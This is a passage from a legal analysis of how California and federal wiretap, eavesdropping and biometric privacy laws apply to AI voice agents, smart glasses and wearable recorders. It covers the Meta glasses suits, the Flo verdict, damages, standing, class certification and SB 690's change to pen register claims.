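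Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg discussed the bystander class while it was still only a proposal, in Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. By September, more than 70 users were suing over intimate footage, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretap claims with the theory that the glasses are a defective product. The defect theory could help people filmed without sound, because it does not require an intercepted communication.

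In *Subia v. Meta Platforms*, filed on 19 October 2026 in the Northern District of California, the plaintiff alleges that his Meta AI glasses recorded conversations when he had not activated them, and that the recordings now appear in his account's Voice Activity Log. He bought the glasses at a LensCrafters in Sacramento in January and wore them daily, including, he says, during sensitive discussions with doctors and financial institutions. *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reports that he is suing under CIPA on behalf of Californian buyers.

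Owners had begun to complain days earlier. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Big surprise*, one said that three pairs had captured conversations without the wake phrase, although there were few such reports. Meta replied on 13 October, "This issue has been resolved", and said that people can review and delete their voice logs. Arntz (2026), in *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase*, points out that Meta did not explain what had gone wrong or what had happened to the audio. Meta had not responded to the suit in court when Levine updated his page on 27 November.

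The log is an advantage the Alexa plaintiffs lacked. If it is complete, each owner can see which conversations Meta captured, and that could help a court count the violations.

Intent will be harder to prove. The complaint says the cause is unknown and cites user reports that the recording light began switching on unexpectedly after a recent software update. If a faulty update was responsible and Meta fixed it promptly, Meta can more credibly call the recordings accidental than Amazon could, because Amazon had long known its error rate. The proposed class also leaves out most of the other people in these conversations, who don't own the glasses and can't open the plaintiff's log.

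The Texas attorney general was investigating Meta's glasses by June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric privacy law, so the state does not need to find an injured bystander to act as plaintiff.

No lawsuit or enforcement action over Bee, Friend or Plaud appears to have made the news. That may be more because few people wear them than because they have any legal advantage. Meta, by contrast, sold more than 7 million pairs of camera-equipped glasses in a year, according to the *Subia* complaint.

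### Why a silent picture gets less protection

Eavesdropping laws protect what people say. In *United States v. Koyomejian* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the Wiretap Act does not regulate silent video surveillance. The Act does cover images while they travel over a network, so a hacker who tapped the link between the glasses and the phone would violate it. But when the wearer sends a picture to Meta, Meta is the intended recipient, and the person in the picture has not sent anything.

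California's appeal courts have disagreed about whether section 632 covers silent images. In *People v. Gibbons* (1989), a man had secretly videotaped himself having sex with women, and the court held that sex can be a confidential communication. In *People v. Drennan* (2000), a school superintendent had hidden a camera in a principal's office, and the court held that the section does not cover pictures without sound. The word "eavesdrop" and the section's references to amplifying devices fit *Drennan* better, but *Gibbons* would help someone filmed in a bedroom by a partner's glasses.

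Other laws cover some of the worst cases. California makes it a crime to film people secretly while they undress, and someone filmed at home can sue for intrusion upon seclusion. People filmed with smart glasses in a shop or on the pavement usually have no claim.

Glasses that record video but not sound carry much less legal risk, even if AI can learn as much from the pictures. Lip-reading software could be an exception. Since 1986 the Wiretap Act has covered interception by means other than hearing, so using such software to turn silent footage of a private conversation into a transcript could count as interception.

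For sound, protection under section 632 depends on where people are talking, because that affects whether they can expect privacy. A couple talking in their kitchen are protected, but they probably aren't if they talk at normal volume on a full bus.

Many places are neither fully private nor fully public. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a reporter took a job with a telephone psychic service and secretly filmed co-workers with a camera hidden in a hat. One of them lost a claim under section 632 of California's Penal Code because the jury found that he could have expected people in the office to overhear him. The California Supreme Court held that he could still sue for intrusion, because people can accept that colleagues will overhear them without accepting that a stranger is filming them. *Sanders* may be the closest precedent for smart glasses at work, but the law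 sets no fixed damages for intrusion.

A pendant that listens all day also picks up conversations between other people. Under federal law, the wearer's consent does not make those recordings legal, because the wearer takes no part in the conversations.

### One working day in Oakland, and the same day in Chicago

Suppose Ruth, who sells dental equipment in Oakland, wears glasses with an AI agent that listens all day. The vendor transcribes everything on its own servers, and the agent drafts Ruth's emails and reminds her of promises she has made. It also identifies people by their voices and faces and gives her their names. The contract lets the vendor train its models on what the glasses collect. Ruth accepted the terms but has told nobody what the glasses do.

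The table shows whose agreement she and the vendor would need, first in Oakland and then if she spent the same day in Chicago.

| Stop | Oakland | Chicago | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast with her husband | Husband (section 632) | Husband, if the recording is secret | Ruth, and perhaps the vendor |
| Mobile call to her sister | Sister (section 632.7) | Sister, if the recording is secret | Ruth and the vendor |
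| Office meeting | Everyone present, if confidential (section 632) | Everyone present, if private and the recording is secret; written releases for voiceprints (BIPA) | Ruth and the vendor, and perhaps her employer |
| Doctor's appointment | Doctor (section 632) | Doctor, if the recording is secret; a written release for the doctor's voiceprint | Ruth and the vendor |
| Paying in a shop | Probably nobody | Written release if the glasses measure the assistant's face or voice | In Chicago, the vendor and perhaps Ruth |
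| Walking down the street | Usually nobody | Written release from anyone whose face or voice the glasses measure | In Chicago, the vendor and perhaps Ruth |

At breakfast, Ruth's liability is easier to establish than the vendor's. Section 632 applies to a person who "uses" a recording device, and the vendor will say that Ruth is the user. Her husband could reply that the recording happens on the vendor's servers and serves the vendor's purposes. Courts have not settled this question. If her husband learns what the glasses do and keeps talking, he may be treated like Tesoriero, who lost her claims over later Alexa recordings once she knew about false activations. A dinner guest would be in a better position to sue.

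How the law treats the phone call depends on how Ruth makes it. If the glasses serve as her headset, the agent hears both sides, and section 632.7 applies even if the sisters discuss only the weather. The section also covers anyone who "assists" in the recording, so the vendor is easier to sue over the call than over the breakfast conversation. If she holds the phone to her ear, the glasses may pick up only her own voice, which she has agreed to.

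Recording a meeting with a wearable device raises the same consent problems as using a notetaker with no visible bot. In Illinois, victims may also be able to sue the device's vendor. The state's eavesdropping law lets them sue an eavesdropper's "principal", which includes anyone who knowingly benefits from another person's illegal eavesdropping. A vendor that trains on recordings while knowing that wearers rarely ask permission might fit that definition. Victims would have to prove their losses or persuade a court to award punitive damages.

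The doctor is also a party to Ruth's appointment at the clinic, even though Ruth may feel entitled to record it as her own. HIPAA does not stop her, because it regulates clinics, insurers and their contractors, not patients. It does not bind the vendor either, because the vendor is working for Ruth.

The waiting room is a greater problem. If the glasses pick up a receptionist quietly asking another patient about a prescription, Ruth is not a party to that conversation, so the recording could violate the Wiretap Act as well as state law. Ruth could say she never meant to record them, but the vendor would find that harder to argue because it designed the device to capture everything in range. BIPA may not protect the other patient, because it excludes information captured "from a patient in a health care setting", which, read literally, would cover the voices of everyone waiting to see a doctor.

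The shop assistant speaks across a counter with other customers nearby, so the conversation probably isn't confidential. A pharmacist who lowers their voice has a better claim to confidentiality. In Chicago, the larger risk is the feature that reminds Ruth of people's names. BIPA exempts photographs, but courts have applied it to face measurements that software takes from photographs. It also defines a "private entity" to include an individual, so Ruth could be liable if a court decided that she collected the measurements. A court could just as easily decide that only the vendor collected them.

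Strangers who talk loudly on the street have little protection from any of these laws. Two people whispering on a bench may have more, especially if a device's microphones catch words that a passer-by could not hear. That protection may not last, because it depends on what people can reasonably expect. If millions of people wore microphones, a judge might decide that nobody could reasonably expect a private conversation in a public place.

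### Does a recording light count as notice?

Meta's glasses have a light that comes on when the camera is recording. The camera will not work if the wearer covers the light, and in July 2026 Meta announced an update that also shuts the camera off if someone has tampered with the light or destroyed it. Meta is also removing Facebook Marketplace listings for disabling the light. It argues that a shutter sound loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that critics say some people don't know what the light means and that it can be hard to see in daylight.

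The light's legal value depends on the statute. It could defeat a claim under section 632, because a person who sees the light and understands it can hardly expect not to be recorded. It would also help in Illinois, where the eavesdropping law applies only to secret recording. It would help much less under section 632.7, which does not depend on what callers expect, and not at all under BIPA, which requires a written release. A light is also weaker notice than the beep in *Smith v. LoanMe*, because people have to be looking at it to notice it. The California Supreme Court did not decide whether even the beep was enough.

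Even a person who understands the light learns only that the camera is on, not whether an AI system is analysing their voice, whether contractors may watch the footage or whether the company will train on it. The bystanders suing Meta say they never agreed to those uses. A light on glasses that recorded all day would be even less useful, because it would always be on and people would soon ignore it.

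Consent also requires a real choice. A passer-by who sees the recording light can cross the road, but a junior employee can't easily walk out of a meeting, nor a patient out of a waiting room. The argument that people consent by staying is therefore stronger on the street, where the law seldom requires their consent to a recording, than in the places where it does.

The owner or manager of a place can avoid the problem by banning the devices. When Mark Zuckerberg came to testify in a Los Angeles courtroom in February 2026, people in his entourage wore Meta glasses despite a ban on recording and were threatened with contempt (Munis, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg’s entourage threatened with contempt for wearing Meta AI glasses*). A clinic or an employer could set a similar rule without deciding whether a visitor had noticed a recording light, though it could not enforce the rule through contempt.

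Getting consent in real time would require more than an indicator light. The agent could ask aloud before taking notes, which might work at a dinner table but not on a crowded pavement. The glasses could also discard other people's words until they agreed, which would be a sensible default but would require the software to tell voices apart. To keep a record of a stranger's refusal, the software would probably have to recognise that person's face or voice, and in Illinois it would need their written release before measuring either.

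## How much can a defendant owe, and what decides whether it pays?

A company that records people without the required permission can owe each of them a fixed sum, so the total depends mostly on how many people it recorded. Suppose a restaurant chain's voice agent takes 100,000 calls from 40,000 Californians, all on mobile phones, and records them without telling anyone. CIPA allows $5,000 per violation. The callers could claim $500 million if each call is a violation, or $200 million if each caller counts only once.

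The words "per violation" support counting each call separately, but plaintiffs don't always ask for the larger total this would produce. In 2025, users of the period-tracking app Flo won a jury verdict against Meta under CIPA. They sought $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025), although the app had asked each of them a series of questions.

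A typical caller in the example phoned two or three times, so the Wiretap Act's $10,000 minimum applies and the total is $400 million. But several appeals courts think a federal judge must award either the full sum or nothing. The callers would also need the crime-tort exception to recover any of it, because the restaurant agreed to the recording.

Settlements are far smaller. Apple paid about $1.10 for each person eligible under the Siri settlement. In the Flo case, Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, and the advertising analytics company Flurry had already settled for $3.5 million. The users' lawyer estimated that the class had 12 to 13 million members, according to Courthouse News' *Menstrual app privacy suit nears $56 million payday*, so the three settlements together come to a little under $5 per member.

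| Basis for the calculation | Total for 40,000 callers |
|---|---|
| CIPA, $5,000 for each of 100,000 calls | $500 million |
| Wiretap Act, $10,000 for each caller | $400 million, or nothing if the judge so decides |
| CIPA, $5,000 for each caller | $200 million |
| Flo settlements, a little under $5 for each eligible person | About $190,000 |
| Siri settlement, about $1.10 for each eligible person | About $44,000 |

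The chain would probably pay more per person than Apple or Google did. Those classes had millions of members, and few lawyers would spend years on a case for a share of $44,000. But even at fifty times the Flo rate, the chain would pay less than $10 million.

People who file claims receive more than these averages because most people don't file. The Flo users' lawyer expected payments of $25 to $96, with Californians getting twice as much as everyone else because their claims had survived summary judgment. The settlement administrator expected 6% of the class to file claims. Judge James Donato called that figure a "failure" and pressed Flo to advertise the settlement on TikTok. He later said he would give final approval but would cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

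### Standing after *Popa v. Microsoft*

Ashley Popa browsed for pet supplies on a shop's website that used Clarity, Microsoft's session replay tool. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law and for intrusion upon seclusion. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held in *Popa v. Microsoft* that she had no standing in federal court because she had not shown a concrete injury.

The judges relied on *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff's harm must resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. In that case, a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. Only those whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue, because an error that nobody else sees does not resemble defamation.

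Popa argued that breaking a privacy law is itself an injury. The judges replied that the common law, the rules judges developed over centuries, never protected privacy in general. It recognised particular wrongs, such as intruding on someone's private affairs or publicising them, both of which must be highly offensive. Clarity had gathered at most Popa's preferences in pet products and the name of her street. The judges left open cases involving "sensitive medical or financial information".

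Her lawyers objected that the law has long protected people from prying eyes, even when their affairs aren't sensitive. The court stood by its decision, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*. The article also reports that the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, had rejected a similar suit against the video game retailer GameStop. The law professor Eric Goldman predicts in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit* that most or all of the session replay cases in the Ninth Circuit will fail for the same reason.

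Trial judges in California have applied *Popa* differently, even to nearly identical complaints about trackers that collect internet addresses and details of a visitor's device. *Uncertainty Continues in California on CIPA Section 638.51 Claims* (Durham, 2026) describes three such rulings on pen register claims. Judge Dana Sabraw dismissed a suit against a retailer in November 2025, and Judge Kenly Kiya Kato dismissed one against a carmaker in December. In January 2026 Judge Eumi Lee, who later let the main claims against Otter proceed, allowed a suit against an entertainment company. She thought the tracking was much more intrusive than what Popa had described.

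Even collecting information about a person's poverty may not count as a concrete injury. In *Timothee v. Meta Platforms* (2026), people who had visited food banks' websites alleged that Meta's tracking software collected their addresses and their intention to seek help with food. Some said it also collected details of their financial hardship and disabilities. The court found no concrete injury and held that the plaintiffs had agreed to Meta's policies, according to Inside Class Actions, a blog by lawyers who defend companies. The plaintiffs can still amend their complaint.

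That ruling is hard to reconcile with the exception for sensitive information in *Popa*, since asking for free food reveals much more about a person than shopping for a pet does. The court found that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Meta received anything sensitive. A judge also dismissed a suit over Meta's software on the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta obtained personal or embarrassing information, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*.

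Suits over recorded speech should meet the standing requirement more easily. Secretly listening to a call is much more like the old wrong of intrusion, as Judge Jenkins found in *Lisota* before she dismissed the case on other grounds. But standing could also depend on what the caller said. Someone who gave the restaurant chain a card number and home address has a stronger argument for standing than someone who ordered a pizza to collect and paid in cash. Under *TransUnion*, every class member who recovers damages in federal court must have standing, so a judge might remove the second caller from the class.

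State courts don't have to apply this rule, because it comes from the part of the U.S. Constitution that limits the power of federal courts. CIPA doesn't require a plaintiff to have suffered actual damages. Plaintiffs who doubt they can show a concrete injury therefore have good reason to sue in a California court, as the plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* did.

Defendants can move large class actions to federal court, but if they then persuade the judge that the plaintiffs lack standing, the judge normally has to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it. When the main defendants and at least two-thirds of the class are Californian, a federal judge must also decline to hear a case that is in federal court only because of the federal class action statute.

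State court is not always better for plaintiffs. Durham found that California's state judges had repeatedly held that the pen register law does not cover website trackers, while the federal judges in California who had addressed the question agreed that it does, although some dismissed the claims for lack of standing.

### When one caller can sue for everyone

If the 40,000 callers could sue only one at a time, few would bother, and the chain would owe a handful of $5,000 awards. The potential liability becomes enormous only if a judge certifies a class, which often depends on whether some callers knew about the recording and continued the call.

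Two 2025 decisions from the Northern District of California, made weeks apart, show how far judges can differ on class certification. In *Calhoun v. Google*, Chrome users who had not linked the browser to a Google account complained that Google had collected their data anyway. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to certify a class that June. Google argued that some users had understood its disclosures or read about the practice in the news, and she agreed that a court would have to ask what each person knew.

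The defendants in the Flo case made the same argument about press coverage. Judge Donato rejected it in May and certified the class, because a jury could look at the articles and decide the question for everyone at once. The defendants had not tried to show that a meaningful share of the class had read the articles. Donato also stressed that Flo had made the same privacy promises to every user.

The difference is partly due to the evidence. Google runs a browser with many settings and had been the subject of years of reporting, whereas every new Flo user went through the same survey. Still, pointing to news coverage may not be enough for a company to defeat a class.

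Later rulings have also gone both ways. In *Timothee*, the court struck out a proposed class of everyone who had used the food banks' websites in the past year, because many of them would never have sent the information at issue. But a California federal judge has certified four classes of Facebook users who say that Meta collected their health information through trackers on healthcare providers' websites. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that the judge rejected Meta's argument that individual questions would dominate.

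The restaurant chain is in the worst position if it records every call the same way with no announcement, because none of the 40,000 callers consented, which makes it easier for them to sue as a class. An announcement on every call would probably defeat most of the claims. If the announcement played at only some branches, the chain could oppose a class by arguing that some callers heard it and others didn't, unless its own records showed which calls included it.

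### Arbitration clauses

Many companies' terms include a clause requiring customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator rather than as a class in court. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states could not invalidate such clauses merely because they ban class actions. A valid clause can therefore end a class action before a court considers what the software did.

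An arbitration clause binds only people who agreed to it, or whom a court treats as having agreed. People who phone a restaurant, join someone else's video meeting or walk past a pair of camera glasses usually haven't accepted the vendor's terms. Arbitration therefore protects the maker of a chatbot or a smart speaker better than the maker of a phone agent. Even a registered user may not be bound by the terms if the sign-up page hid them, which was xAI's problem when it tried to move the Grok suit to Texas.

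Lawyers have also used arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them. In a mass arbitration, a law firm files thousands of individual demands at once, and the company has to pay a fee for each under its own terms or the arbitration provider's rules. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Amazon had faced more than 75,000 demands, largely over Alexa recordings, and tens of millions of dollars in fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement, and the main Alexa litigation then went ahead in court.

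Other companies rewrote their clauses so that an arbitrator would decide a few test cases first. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's version, which let rulings in the test cases bind customers who had taken no part in them. A company can still design a fairer system of test cases, but it can no longer assume that an arbitration clause will protect it from thousands of small claims.

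### *Frasco v. Flo Health*

Most defendants settle or win before trial, but Meta went before a jury in July 2025 in a case involving Flo, then among the most popular period trackers in the United States. Anyone who signed up for Flo had to complete a survey that asked whether she wanted to get pregnant or just track her cycle, when her last period had started, how long her periods and cycles usually lasted, and when she was born.

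Flo had told users it would keep such information confidential. But its app contained a Meta software kit, a ready-made component that developers use to measure how people use their apps. According to the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), the kit sent Meta information about users' periods and pregnancies, and the record showed that Meta used the data it collected for advertising and machine learning.

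The federal claim against Meta failed before trial. Judge Donato held that Flo had consented to Meta's data collection, which was enough under the Wiretap Act (*Summary Judgment Order re Meta and Flo*, Northern District of California). He also declined to certify the claim under CIPA section 631. That left section 632, which bans recording confidential communications.

Google settled two weeks before the trial, and Flo settled on 31 July, the ninth or tenth day of the trial, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow. Meta presented no further evidence after the plaintiffs finished. On 1 August, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded the women's confidential communications without their consent.

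The choice of section 632 seems to have mattered a great deal. Two months later, Jane Doe's section 631 claim against Meta failed in *Eating Recovery Center* because Meta received the data after a 0.2-second delay and so had not read her messages in transit. Section 632 does not require that messages be read in transit. It does require confidentiality, which defence lawyers say a website visitor can never show, but the Flo users could point to Flo's promises.

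Intent was the most contested issue. Meta said it did not want people's health information and that its terms protected personal data. The plaintiffs responded by showing that Meta employees had joked about the data; one wrote, "May the flow be with you". The judge gave the jury the "substantial certainty" test from *People v. Superior Court*, which also matters to makers of voice assistants.

After the verdict, Meta argued that this test should not apply to a company that just offers a product for others to use. Judge Donato found no such distinction in the law and upheld the verdict in September 2025. If an appeals court agrees, vendors of notetakers and wearable devices will find it harder to argue that only their customers record anyone.

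He also held that CIPA gives judges no discretion over damages. Meta wanted him to consider the severity of each violation and the extent of the intrusion on each woman's privacy, as judges do under the Wiretap Act. He said Congress had made damages optional under that law, whereas California's legislature had set the amount. If a company secretly records a woman's conversation, she can claim that amount without any further injury.

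At $5,000 each, about 1.6 million possible claimants could be owed a total of $8 billion. At a hearing on 30 September, the judge said Meta's objections to the users' evidence on class size were "not grounded in reality" but made no ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025) reports that Meta was already preparing to appeal. Almost a year later, the sum was still only a potential bill of $6 billion, enough to cover 1.2 million women at the same rate, according to *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026).

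Google faced the same certified claim under section 632 and settled for $48 million, less than a hundredth of what Meta may owe. Jury verdicts don't set a precedent (Bloomberg Law, *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping*), but a general counsel deciding whether to settle will notice the difference.

### Can an award be too large?

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits damages. Since 1919, the test has been whether an award is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal robocalls, which came to $925 million at $500 each. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that in rare cases the total can violate due process even when the amount per call does not, and it told the trial judge to reconsider the award.

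The constitutional argument against excessive damages matters more under CIPA than under the Wiretap Act, because the latter lets a judge avoid an absurd result by awarding nothing. If Judge Donato is right that CIPA allows no such discretion, the Constitution may be the main limit left. He has not decided whether the Constitution limits damages in the Flo case, where Meta raised excessive damages in a single undeveloped sentence about whether the case should be a class action.

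Meta could reasonably argue that $6 billion is disproportionate, since the women did not have to prove any financial loss. The users can answer that $5,000 is not excessive for secretly recording information about a woman's reproductive health, and that the total is large only because Meta did it to so many people. The restaurant chain would have a stronger argument than Meta, because a $200 million award over recorded pizza orders could ruin the business and most of the callers would have lost very little.

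No one can plan around a limit this vague. A defendant can raise it only after losing, and by then most companies have settled.

### Why small businesses pay

A small business is unlikely to get far enough in court to use any of these defences. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Alliance for Legal Fairness, a group that lobbied to narrow CIPA, on how lawyers target such businesses with demand letters. In one example, a Los Angeles lawyer working alone pursued about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff was always the same second lawyer, and neither lawyer had been a customer of any of the companies. Settlement demands under CIPA ranged from $20,000 to $5 billion.

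The Alliance had an interest in choosing examples that looked bad, but the committee accepted that the law on pen registers had encouraged abusive suits. Settling can also save a business money even when it would certainly win in court. Suppose a plumbing company receives a letter demanding $10,000 over the software on its website, and a lawyer would charge $30,000 to get the case dismissed. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so the company would save $20,000 by paying the demand.

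One person who visited a website once can claim only $5,000. A demand for four times as much still makes sense, because the business is paying to avoid legal fees and the risk that the plaintiff will sue on behalf of every other visitor.

Lawyers can send the same demand letter to many businesses at little cost, so they don't need strong cases. If one business refuses to pay, they can move on to the next. The standing decision in *Popa* helps defendants less than it might, because a plaintiff can threaten to sue in state court instead.

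### Vendor or deployer?

Whether plaintiffs sue the vendor or the deployer depends on the product. In suits over phone calls, they have mostly sued vendors, including ConverseNow, Google, Invoca and Pegasystems. One suit against a vendor can cover callers to all of its customers, and the vendor usually has more money than a single customer such as a restaurant. Plaintiffs in the notetaker suits have also sued vendors, since the meeting's host may be their colleague or client.

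Patients who object to AI medical scribes have sued the clinics, which section 632 covers directly. In website cases, plaintiffs usually sue the site's owner for aiding the software company, because the owner is easy to find and a small one is more likely to settle quickly. Under federal law, plaintiffs have more reason to sue the vendor, because they can't sue the owner for procuring the interception.

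Companies can shift some of the cost by contract. A restaurant chain, for example, can ask its vendor to pay any wiretap claims, but that promise is worth only as much as the vendor can afford. A vendor with a few million dollars in the bank could not cover a $200 million claim, so the plaintiffs would have reason to pursue the restaurant chain as well.

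## What have lawmakers changed, and what rules could replace the old ones?

Small businesses that had paid to settle demand letters wanted California's legislators to change the law, and in 2026 the legislators partly did so. Senate Bill 690 (SB 690) ends private suits over websites and apps under CIPA section 638.51, which bans unauthorised pen registers. It does not change sections 631, 632 and 632.7, which nearly all claims against AI that listens rely on. The bill was originally a far wider exemption that could have ended most of those claims too, and Governor Gavin Newsom has asked legislators to return to the subject in 2027.

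### How a rule for the police reached ordinary websites

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police did not need a warrant to use a pen register to record the numbers a person dialed, because callers already give those numbers to the telephone company. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring a court order. In 2001 it extended the definition of a pen register to cover "routing" and "addressing" information and any "process" that records it, according to *Explaining pen register* (Rijo, 2026).

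California copied the federal definition in 2015 so its police could lawfully obtain such orders. Legislators, who do not seem to have considered websites, put the ban in the same chapter as the wiretapping rules, so anyone injured by a violation could claim $5,000.

The change came in July 2023, when a federal judge in California held in *Greenley v. Kochava* that software that identifies people and gathers data about them could be a "process". Kochava, a data broker, supplied app developers with code that allegedly collected users' locations in secret so that Kochava could sell them.

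Plaintiffs then applied the idea to ordinary websites. A browser has to send a site its IP address, a number the site uses to return the page. Advertising and analytics scripts on the site usually send the same address to another company. Plaintiffs argue that the site's owner has therefore installed, without a court order, a process that records addressing information.

Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026) explains that these claims are easier to plead than claims under sections 631 and 632. The plaintiff does not have to show that anyone captured a message's contents or that the communication was confidential. Most commercial sites use such scripts, so lawyers can find potential defendants by checking websites.

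The exceptions in section 638.51, including the one for consent, apply only to communications providers. Read literally, the section would require a bakery to get a court order before counting visitors to its website, but judges have generally assumed that a visitor's consent is enough.

The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored SB 690, said that plaintiffs had filed about 600 suits by early 2025 and 4,000 by mid-2026. It did not count pen register claims separately from other CIPA claims, though it said most current suits relied on pen register claims. Johnson's *Wiretapping change sparks big privacy fight in the Golden State* (2026) notes that estimates vary widely. Defence lawyers told CalMatters (2026) that plaintiffs had filed more than 4,000 claims over four years, which is consistent with the Alliance's figures if those are running totals.

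A few lawyers account for much of the growth in lawsuits. By the Alliance's count, a handful of law firms filed 70% of the suits, and one lawyer working alone filed 147 in under a year. Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family installs solar panels, told CalMatters they were "completely blindsided" when a suit for more than $35,000 arrived in the post in May 2026.

### *Variety Media v. Superior Court*

The outcome of a pen register suit depended heavily on whether a state or federal judge heard it. On 26 June 2026 a federal judge approved a $3.85 million settlement with the *Los Angeles Times*, three weeks after a state court dismissed a nearly identical claim, according to Spencer Fane's *CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* (2026).

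State judges tended to reason that sending an IP address is simply how the internet works. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), a federal judge answered that people who give their IP address to a website have not necessarily agreed to give it to advertising companies. Both points are reasonable, but the federal judge's fits the statute's wording better because that wording does not mention telephones.

Sean Rose sued Variety Media, which publishes entertainment news, and the trial judge refused to dismiss the suit. In *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, a tentative ruling dated 21 August 2026, the California Court of Appeal rejected Variety's main argument, that section 638.51 covers only telephones. Federal law already covered the internet when California copied the federal definition. If the state version covered only telephones, Californian police could follow it when tracking internet traffic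 and still break federal law.

The judges also rejected two arguments that companies often make in wiretapping cases. Variety said the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which gives people rights over data that businesses hold about them, should govern websites instead. The judges replied that informing consumers, as that Act requires, does not excuse a business from getting the consent that CIPA requires. They also declined to apply the rule of lenity because federal courts had been reading the same definition to cover the internet for decades, which gave companies fair warning.

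Variety nonetheless won on a narrower point. A pen register on a phone line records the numbers the target dials, not the target's own number. The judges reasoned that an online pen register must record where a message is going, whereas a visitor's IP address shows where it came from. They proposed to dismiss Rose's complaint but let him amend it because Variety had raised this argument only in its final brief.

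Under this reading, most pen register suits over websites would fail, because device details and cookies also identify the visitor. Plaintiffs might instead call the same script a trap and trace device, which records the source of incoming communications. Section 638.51 restricts those devices too.

The ruling could still change after oral argument, which the court had scheduled for 25 August. *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit* (Rijo, 2026) still cited the tentative version on 1 October. If a final opinion keeps the passage on the Consumer Privacy Act, plaintiffs suing AI vendors under section 631 will quote it. The passage on lenity would help them less, because it relies on decades of federal rulings about an identical definition, and section 631's clause on reading messages has no federal equivalent.

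### The exemption that did not pass

Senator Anna Caballero's first version of SB 690 would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA. The phrase covered processing that consumers can opt out of under the Consumer Privacy Act, and any processing for a "business purpose" as that Act defines it. The exemption would have applied to both criminal and civil liability, and to the sections on wiretapping, recording and pen registers. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 3 June 2025, according to Potomac Law's *A California Invasion of Privacy Act Litigation Sanity Check*.

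That version would have mattered far more to listening AI than the one that became law. The Consumer Privacy Act's list of business purposes includes providing customer service, processing orders and improving a company's own service. ConverseNow could have claimed all of these for its pizza calls, and Otter could have claimed the last for training its models on meetings. Plaintiffs could still have argued that a company's use of data was not "reasonably necessary and proportionate", as the Act requires, but the dispute would no longer have been about whether anyone had agreed to the recording.

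The bill stalled in 2025 after labour leaders and advocates for domestic violence victims objected. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it on 1 July 2026, its staff called the exemption "too blunt". They pointed out that it applied beyond websites and could have protected a business that secretly recorded private conversations. People who don't know they are being recorded can't use the right to opt out that the sponsors said they could rely on.

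The staff also thought the sections of CIPA deserved different treatment. In their view, pen register suits were mostly about the ordinary running of websites, while cases under sections 631 and 632 often involved serious intrusions. Their examples included the Flo verdict and a suit alleging that Meta used a hidden channel inside Android phones to link people's browsing to their accounts, and changed its technique to avoid detection. A federal judge had let the section 631 claim against Meta proceed in May 2026.

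Caballero agreed to drop everything in the bill except the change to pen register suits. Both houses passed the narrower version on 28 August with no votes against it.

### What the new law changes

From 1 January 2027, only the attorney general can sue a private business under section 638.51 over conduct on a website or app. The conduct remains illegal, as WilmerHale stresses. The attorney general can use the same remedies that private plaintiffs had, so a business could still owe $5,000 per violation.

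The final text of SB 690 also applies the change to pending claims in suits filed within the two years before that date. Rose sued in 2025, so he will lose the private claim even if the judges let him amend it. A suit filed in 2024 appears to survive, which is odd for a law meant to protect defendants. The committee's staff expected someone to challenge the retroactive part as unconstitutional and proposed a clause that would save the rest of the law if a court struck that part down.

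Pen register suits over telephone calls are still possible. In theory, someone who calls a restaurant could sue an AI vendor for logging their number without permission. *Penal Code section 638.51*, as published by Public.Law, lets communications providers collect such data to operate their services, but a vendor like ConverseNow might not count as one.

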